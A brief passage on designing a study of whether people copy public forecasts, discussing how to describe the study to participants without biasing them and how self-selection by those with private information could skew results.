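Participants should know in advance what data the researchers will collect and that they may see a public forecast. But if the invitation says the study is about copying, they may try not to copy. The researchers could describe it as a study of how forecasts change, which is true, and explain the details afterwards.

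The people who refuse to take part may be those with the most private information. If employees with secret evidence stay away and people who mostly read public reports sign up, the study will underestimate how much private exchange usually takes place.
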